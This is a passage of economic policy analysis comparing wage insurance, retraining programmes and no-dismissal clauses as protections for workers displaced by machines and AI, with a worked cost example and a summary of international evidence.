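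Governments can instead protect workers directly, whichever firm they worked for. If someone loses a job and takes one with lower pay, wage insurance covers part of the difference. Suppose the 12 dismissed workers all find jobs that pay €10,000 a year less, and the government covers half of the gap for two years. That costs €120,000, about a fifth of what the firm would have to spend to avoid the dismissals. Each worker still loses €5,000 a year during those two years and €10,000 a year after the payments stop.

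Anthropic's review of the evidence finds encouraging results in the United States, where wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany were less favourable. Wage insurance also does not help people who cannot find another job or school-leavers who have not found their first job.

Retraining open to everyone can help both groups, but the results depend on its design. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, while shorter courses linked to particular employers and industries have produced significant income gains. Those courses prepare people for existing jobs, so they would help less if AI reduced hiring across many occupations at once.

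Unlike both policies, a no-dismissal clause lets the machinist retrain while earning a wage, for a post at a firm that already knows their work. When the state helps buy an expensive machine, the clause's benefits may outweigh its drawbacks, and the government can add trainee posts to protect applicants. When a firm adopts a cheap AI subscription, the state has too little to offer in return for such a clause, so workers have to rely on wage insurance, open training and whatever their unions can negotiate.
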